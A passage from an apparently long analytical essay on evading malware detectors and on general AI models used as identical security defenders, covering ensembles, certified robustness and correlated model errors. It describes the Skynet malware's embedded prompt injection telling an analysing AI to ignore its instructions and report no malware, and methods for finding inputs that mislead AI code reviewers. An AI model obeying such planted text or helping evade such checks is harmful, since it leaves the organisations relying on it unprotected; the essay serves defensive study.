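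Microsoft also wrote that these monotonic models were key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance. A monotonic model used alone does prevent such attacks. But Defender combines the results of all its classifiers, so harmless additions may still change the final result if the ordinary classifiers can override a monotonic one.

### A different copy for each customer

A vendor could also give each customer a slightly different detector, so that a file that evades one copy might be caught by another. It could train each copy separately, or use a secret key to choose which features each copy examines. Using a key would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because the vendor could publish the method and keep only the keys secret.

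Varying the detector between customers is only partly like address randomisation. A program works equally well wherever its parts are in memory, so its maker can move them freely to disrupt exploits that rely on their location. An evasion relies on the detector's verdict, which the vendor can't vary as freely because every copy has to flag the same malware and pass the same harmless files. The copies can differ only on files the vendor is unsure about, and copies trained on similar examples will tend to agree about many of those too. For example, if text from games is common in harmless software and rare in malware, every well-trained copy is likely to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless.

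Suppose each customer's copy of the original toy detector, with its negative weights, uses all of the malicious features but only a random half of the harmless-looking ones. The password stealer still needs at least eight additions that count, but its author does not know which additions the victim's copy will count.

| Harmless-looking items added | Identical copies evaded | Varied copies evaded |
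|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 87% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.7% |

Varying the detector between customers stops a malicious file that was changed just enough to evade identical copies. The attacker can respond by adding more to the file, since malware authors have little reason to keep their changes small. Variation also removes half of the evidence in favour of harmless programs, which would cause more false alarms. These would affect different programs for different customers, so the vendor would have trouble testing for them before release.

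Better results come from image recognition. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, tested copies of networks that recognise traffic signs. When they trained the copies separately, only 6.5% of the successful attacks that one method found against one copy also worked on another.

They reduced this to 0.5% by adding a component to each copy, which takes less computation than retraining it. The component creates weak spots that other copies do not have, and an attacker's search tends to end at one of them. If the same rate applied to a detector with a million customers, a file that evaded the attacker's copy would evade about 5,000 others.

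This rate is unlikely to apply to antivirus software. Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers could query their own copy but not look inside it, and suggested special hardware to keep them out. Someone who can take a detector apart might find the added component and remove it. The attacks in the study also relied on small changes to an image. Pooling several customers' copies weakened the protection, but only gradually.

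Tests on malware are less encouraging. Rashid and Such studied moving target defences, which vary the detector over time by switching between several models or replacing them after a set number of queries. Their simulated attackers did not know that the detector was changing. They trained several types of model to imitate it and used only altered files that evaded most of the imitations, reasoning that these would probably evade whichever model was active. The attackers achieved high evasion rates on both Android and Windows data.

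### Several detectors together

A vendor can instead run several detectors on every machine and combine their verdicts. The rule for combining them affects how much malware they miss and how many harmless files they flag. Suppose three detectors each miss 5% of malware and flag 0.1% of harmless files, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Malware missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
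| One detector | 5% | 0.1% |
| Flag if any of the three objects | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Flag if at least two object | 0.7% | 0.0003% |

Treating a file as malicious if any one of several scanners flags it makes evasion hardest, but it also combines the false positives of every scanner. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) treats these false positives as the main drawback of running several scanners. It cites a test in which about a quarter of the products on VirusTotal flagged more than 70% of harmless files whose code had been disguised. Adding such a product would raise almost any group's detection rate, but the group would then flag too many harmless files to be usable.

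Real detectors make related errors, partly because they are trained on related data. Herzog and colleagues, for example, labelled an app as malicious if at least two products on VirusTotal flagged it. This is practical for hundreds of thousands of apps, but any detector trained on such labels learns the other products' mistakes. It is trained to treat malware that evaded nearly all of them as harmless.

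Detectors that examine the same features are especially likely to fail together. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studied detectors that look for abnormal images by examining a neural network's internal activity. An attack designed to evade one of them also reduced another's detection rate to zero, because both used the same internal features. Combining detectors from two layers of the network did not help against an attack designed to evade both. One detector flagged every altered image, but in a test on fresh images it also flagged 77% of normal ones. These results suggest a similar risk for malware detectors, but malware is harder to alter than images, so such attacks may be less effective against them.

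The detector in *Against All Odds* combined several types of model with its stateful defence. It took first place while independent attackers tried various methods against it, which suggests that using different types of model in one product helps. But the whole combination won, so the result does not show how much the different models contributed.

### Proofs of robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind can alter a detector's verdict on a given file. It would end the usual cycle in which researchers test a defence against known attacks and someone later invents a stronger attack.

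One way to obtain such a proof is to classify many parts of a file separately and take a majority vote. Suppose a detector divides a file into 100 blocks and classifies 70 as malicious and 30 as harmless. Altering a block can change only that block's vote, so an attacker who alters 19 blocks can at most reduce the majority to 51 to 49. The file is still classified as malicious, whatever the attacker writes in those blocks. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes a detector of this general type built on MalConv.

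The guarantee covers altered blocks but not added ones. If the attacker leaves the original file unchanged and appends 41 harmless-looking blocks, the vote becomes 70 to 71 and the file passes. A different method can cover appended data but has its own limits. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* compares detectors that cover different kinds of change. For example, one covers appended or overwritten bytes, and another covers altered features of PDF documents.

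A related technique, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered versions of a file and takes the most common verdict. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of the input, and can guarantee that a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements will not change the verdict. It adjusts the share it deletes to the length of the input, which improves the balance between accuracy and protection. Checking many versions can be slow. A detector that needed a hundredth of a second for each of 1,000 versions would take ten seconds per file.

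*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* calls limits on the size of a change unrealistic for malware, because an attacker can add as much as they like. The guarantee for monotonic detectors covers any number of additions but no removals. No certificate makes the original verdict correct. If the detector already classifies a malicious file as harmless, the certificate only guarantees that small changes won't alter that verdict.

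### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several protections so that an attack must defeat each of them. Detectors that all read the same file are a weak version of this. Protections are more independent if they act at different times or rely on different information.

The CERT Coordination Center, Skylight and TrustedSec all recommended using other defenses alongside the detector. CERT, for example, advised Cylance's customers to have an email server, web proxy or network monitor check files as well.

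The 2019 contest results support this advice. MRG Effitas found that traditional signatures still detected most of the files to which contestants had appended data, although those files had evaded at least one of the learned models. Inserting sections was more effective and reduced the number of products that detected some files. The company concluded that combining methods makes evasion harder but not impossible, and probably produces more false alarms.

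Elze also recommends defences other than detectors. An organisation can allow only approved programs to run, which stops much unknown malware even when the antivirus program misses it. It can check for logins from unexpected places, which may indicate stolen passwords, and plant decoy accounts that no honest employee would use. He suggests tracing serious alerts back to the product that raised them. If most come from one product, he argues, the other layers provide no real protection.

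A layer of defense adds less protection if the attacker can test attacks against it beforehand. Suppose an email filter, an antivirus program and a list of approved programs each independently stop 90% of attacks. One attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the attacker has copies of the filter and the antivirus program and keeps changing a file until it evades both, only the list can still stop it, and one attack in ten gets through.

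Protections that each organisation sets up for itself provide some of the variety that is hard to build into a detector. Two companies with the same antivirus program will probably have different lists of approved software and different decoys, and an outsider cannot buy a copy of either. However, these protections require staff to approve new programs and investigate alerts, which few households or small firms can manage.

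Layers from a single vendor give less variety than layers from several vendors. Microsoft describes many detection engines within Defender, including models for particular file types and the monotonic models. An attacker has to defeat more than one of them, but the combination is the same for every customer. An additional product can also bring its own software flaws. The Witty worm, for example, infected ISS customers through their firewalls.

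### Which remedies have the best evidence

Monotonic models rank highest because a proof, tests against attackers who knew the model, and years of use in Defender all support them. But the evidence covers only attacks that add features. Because monotonic models are less accurate, most vendors should run them alongside ordinary models.

Defence in depth ranks second because it is the only remedy here that still protects customers after a detector has failed completely. The evidence for it is mainly individual cases and expert advice, and one source, TrustedSec, sells security services. Fast updates rank third. They work well against files that a vendor has already seen, but the results of retraining against a persistent attacker range from good to useless.

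Combining different detectors ranks fourth, based on one contest. Moving decisions to a server ranks just below it. This clearly prevents attackers from taking the model apart, but the evidence that it reduces successful evasion comes largely from Microsoft's own account. Certified methods based on small changes have rigorous proofs, but the proofs cover only attacks that make small changes, and malware authors can usually attack in other ways.

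Little evidence so far supports varying the detector for each customer, since the best results concern traffic signs and the related moving target defences did badly on malware. Obfuscation comes last because researchers got past it in both Chrome and Cylance's product, and by 2026 language models had made doing so much faster.

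## AI models as identical defenders

Security teams now give general AI models some of the work that specialised detectors or people used to do, such as reading alerts, screening files and messages, and reviewing code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a system at Airbnb that checks proposed software changes for security flaws before programmers merge them. A general model reads text and writes its verdict in words, so it doesn't use a fixed list of features like the one in Cylance's detector. But its answers depend on its weights, which are the same in every copy of the model.

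The 2003 argument about operating systems can be restated for these defenders:

1. Many defenders run the same weights.
2. An opponent can obtain the model or a close substitute.
3. A private search finds an input that misleads it.
4. The input also misleads other copies, although they answer partly at random and have different instructions, tools and memory.
5. The defenders do not notice the fault and correct it in time.

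If all five premises hold, one input can cause a correlated failure of many defenders.

### Which defenders share a model

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that six companies hold 57.7% of the business market for endpoint protection, which is security software for office computers and similar devices. Leading products now include automatic components that act alongside the rules a customer sets.

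The 57.7% measures market share, not shared weights. One vendor may use several models, and two vendors may rent the same one. Vendors keep their products' decision logic secret, so outsiders can't count how many customers depend on one set of weights. Brand names may be as poor a guide to shared models as they are to shared antivirus engines. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

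Different models may also set up similar defences. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, protected a network of eight computers with Microsoft Defender and attacked it with their company's automatic intrusion tester. Between attacks, an AI agent (a model that can act through other software) chose which of 26 optional protections to switch on. They tested two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, and the other using Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model that Cisco built for security work. In six of the eight trials, the agents arrived at the same three protections.

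The experiment's design may explain much of this agreement. Both agents chose from the same list, had a budget for only two or three upgrades per round, and had to make choices that passed the same automatic check.

The rules also produced less than 2% of the recorded blocks. Defender's own automatic layer, which the agents did not control, produced the rest. Microsoft's log undercounts the rules' blocks because it records each process at most once an hour. Even so, a customer who replaced one agent with the other would probably have kept the layer that did most of the blocking, along with any weakness in it.

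### How close a substitute an opponent can get

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If a defender uses one of these open-weight models, an opponent can get an exact copy.

Closed models run on servers that their developers or hosting companies control. An opponent can pay to use a closed model, but the host can see the attempts. An opponent who stole the weights could test the exact model privately, but would have to break into a company with strong reasons to guard them. An easier option is to practise on an open-weight model that resembles the closed one.

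*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 337. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

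The gap in cybersecurity was wider in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap may have changed since.

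Both measurements concern ability, and equally capable models can still make different mistakes. An opponent needs a substitute that makes the same mistakes as the defender. The three-month gap therefore shows how soon an opponent can have a comparably capable model to practise on, but not how often an input that misleads that model will also mislead the closed one.

The gap also matters less if defenders do not use the newest models. A company that screens millions of messages a day may choose an older or cheaper model, and the best open-weight model may already surpass it.

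### Misleading an AI analyst

At least one malware author has tried to stop an AI model from detecting a file by giving it instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program, named Skynet by its author, that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained a message telling any AI model that analysed it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

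The message failed when Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis.

The program seemed unfinished. It collected information from the computer but only displayed it on the screen, and it set up resources that it never used. Check Point thought the message was poorly written and could not tell whether the author meant it seriously. The company expected more such attempts as security products came to rely on AI, just as the arrival of sandboxes had led to hundreds of ways to evade them.

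This case is weak evidence against the third premise, that an opponent searches until something works. Nothing in Check Point's account suggests that Skynet's author had tested the message on any model. The failure does show that telling a model to ignore its instructions was not enough in 2025. Such a message may also make the file look suspicious, because there is little reason for an ordinary program to include a message telling a security analyst that it is harmless.

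Models also miss flaws when nobody is trying to evade them. In a test of code review, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed six of 78 flawed samples and Claude Opus 4.7 missed seven. If an attacker's samples evaded Sonnet only as often as these ordinary ones did, and each attempt was independent, 38 private attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Sonnet also wrongly flagged 31 of 72 harmless samples. Instructions that reduced these false alarms would probably make it miss more flaws.

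An opponent can also look for edits that change a model's verdict without changing what the program does. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which small edits of this kind altered models' verdicts on whether a program was vulnerable. In the paper's own preliminary study, the models almost never misread the local structure of the code, so their errors were errors of judgement.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri give examples of such errors. Sonnet sometimes found a safeguard near the suspicious code and stopped without checking that it covered the case in question. In another review, Sonnet noticed code that bypassed a permission check but described it only as an unusual way to write the program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could use the same code to act on behalf of any user.

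These results make it likely that a long search would find an input that misleads a given model. But the opponent's task is harder than the calculation suggests, because the input also has to do the harm the opponent wants.

### An input that works four times in five

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of its answer and usually picks one at random, so the same copy can answer the same question differently. This randomness might seem to provide the variety that a monoculture lacks.

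Suppose an attacker finds a malicious file that misleads a model on 80% of runs, and sends it to 1,000 organisations that each check it once with that model. About 800 will let it through. If the runs are independent, the number will almost always be between 760 and 840.

An organisation could run the model several times on each file. The table assumes that each run also has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless file.

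| How the organisation decides | Malicious file passes | Harmless file wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 1% |
| Majority of three runs | 90% | 0.03% |
| Flag if any of three runs objects | 51% | 3% |
| Flag if any of ten runs objects | 11% | 10% |

When a file misleads the model on most runs, taking a majority vote across repeated runs makes the model easier to mislead. Rejecting a file if any of ten runs flags it catches such a file most of the time, but it takes ten times as much computing and produces far too many false alarms. The attacker could also keep searching for a file that misleads the model on 99% of runs, which would pass all ten about 90% of the time.

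Randomness is more useful for providing a warning. In the example, about 200 organisations flag the file, and there is only about a 1% chance that none of the first 20 recipients does. If the file evaded a detector that gives the same verdict everywhere, no organisation would flag it.

Real runs are less independent than this calculation assumes. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models look for security flaws in ten small JavaScript projects and ran every scan five times. Of the 158 findings that matched a reference list, 134 appeared in all five scans. The models also missed the same flaws repeatedly. At both settings tested, Claude Opus 4.6 never found any of the listed flaws of four of the 17 types.

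The models could also repeat a false alarm. In one project, all 25 scans reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query. The code looked like a well-known mistake, but it printed the query instead of sending it to a database. Randomness had more effect on the models' other findings outside the reference list. Of 161 findings outside the list, 80 appeared in only one of five scans.

The company Snyk ran this study and used its own product to produce the reference list, so the results are a poor way to compare the models with that product. They are better evidence of how consistently the models answer, and they suggest that a model often makes the same mistake on all ten runs. If so, the table's last row is too optimistic. The early warning would also be weaker, because no recipient would flag a file that misled the model on every run.

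### Instructions, tools and memory

Copies of one model can differ more because of their tasks than because of chance. In Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's study, Sonnet 4.6 found 32% of known flaws when it reviewed the software changes that had introduced them, and 71% when it searched the code as it stood just before programmers fixed them.

The instructions for reviewing changes told the model to consider only new flaws and to let a theoretical problem pass rather than raise a false alarm. The instructions for searching the code called for a thorough audit, and Sonnet took nearly twice as many steps, such as opening files, in that task. The amount of code to examine and some of the flaws also differed between the tasks, so the instructions were not the only cause of the gap. The samples were small, with 40 flaws in one task and 49 in the other.

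An opponent who tests an input under instructions that differ from the defenders' may misjudge how well it will work. Suppose the input misleads 80% of runs under the guessed instructions but only 30% under a different set. If half of the organisations use each set, the input still gets past 55% of them on average. The opponent can also privately test several versions of the input under many plausible sets of instructions and keep the one that works most widely.

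This variety gives some protection to organisations that write their own instructions and connect their own tools. Customers who buy a finished product may not have that protection, because the vendor may supply the same instructions and tools to all of them.

A defender's response can also depend on earlier events. On 18 May Prinos and Brush recorded 111 blocks by Defender's automatic layer during an attack on their test network. Two days later, with the same settings, they recorded 991. Part of the increase may be due to alerts left over from earlier attacks, which raised the computers' risk ratings and made Defender react more strongly. New kinds of block also appeared in the log during the same period, so Microsoft may have changed the service.

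Defender's automatic layer is a commercial security system, not a general language model, so the comparison is loose. But an AI agent that keeps notes on past alerts could vary in a similar way. An attacker who tests on a newly installed copy would not see how a copy behaves after months of handling one company's alerts.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Using different models would help most if they made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from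 different companies.

Pairs of models from different families may still fail together almost as often as pairs from the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this with a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept

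*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

of them. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap that comes from similar errors.

| Each model accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of false claims | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

The correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families are pairwise averages from Gorbett and colleagues. They studied 15 open-weight models and used simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to judge what it accepted. In the table, choosing a model from a different family reduces joint errors by about a fifth, while halving each model's error rate reduces them by more than half.

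The measured benefit of choosing a different family was even smaller. When two models came from the same family, both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. This suggests that when a company adds a second model to check the first, the second model's accuracy matters more than its maker.

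Larger groups also contain less variety than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI models gave only about as much independent information as two would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often produced a different answer.

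Comparing models in pairs can also hide cases in which all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs had implied a rate of only 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An opponent who can choose the input needs only one that defeats every model, so these rare failures matter more than how often an average pair fails together.

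Most of these tests did not involve security, but models that review code also share blind spots. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* found samples that every tested model, including one built for security, misjudged. Other weaknesses are specific to particular models. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that GPT-5.5 three times opened a file containing a well-known dangerous operation and reported nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught this type of flaw.

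These studies all measured mistakes on ordinary inputs, not on inputs designed to mislead a model. An input tailored closely to one model's peculiarities may fail to mislead others, as many altered malware files did. An attacker can reduce this problem by testing candidate inputs on several open-weight models and keeping only the inputs that mislead all of them.

### Noticing and correcting the fault

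The models that opponents can test in secret are generally the hardest to correct. An opponent can download an open-weight model and test it privately, and if 1,000 organisations run that model on their own machines, each has to install the correction itself. A closed model on its developer's servers is harder to test unobserved, and the developer can correct it for every customer with one change.

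Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used two closed models whose names did not identify a fixed version, so the provider could have changed either model's behaviour at any time. Such an update might stop an opponent's input from working even if nobody had noticed the input.

A host that can see the attempts may still not recognise them. A request to judge an opponent's test file may look much like a customer's request to judge a suspicious attachment, and a successful attack would not raise an alarm. Elze advises organisations to collect the raw records of program activity and network traffic so they can look for attacks that a security product missed.

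The early warning in the 80% example helps only if the opponent moves slowly. If the opponent sends the file to one organisation a day, an alarm is likely within the first week, and a host that investigates it could protect most of the remaining targets. If the opponent sends the file to all 1,000 at once, about 800 let it through before anyone can respond.

As with an ordinary detector, blocking one file is much faster than correcting the underlying weakness. The host of a language model can also add a sentence to the model's instructions, which is quicker than retraining it.

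Publishing a correction can also help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A change to a model's weights is much harder to interpret than a change to a program, but an attacker could run the old and new versions of an open-weight model on the same inputs and look for verdicts that had changed, while many organisations were still using the old version. The host of a closed model can replace the old version without giving anyone a copy to compare.

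A capable defender may also avoid the error. It can treat a message like Skynet's as a reason for suspicion, or look for evidence that the opponent did not write. For example, it can run a file in a sandbox, check who sent it or compare its own verdict with another tool's. Tal and colleagues found that this comparison can expose errors by either tool. Harmless database code misled the models in all 25 scans, but Snyk's conventional scanner correctly ignored it. In another project, all 25 scans by the models reported what was probably a real flaw that the scanner had missed.

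This protection depends on the defender looking for more evidence. In 12 of its 40 reviews of software changes, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any file beyond the change itself. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that these cases were concentrated among small changes, such as one-line edits and new settings, which are also where programmers most often introduce permission flaws unnoticed.
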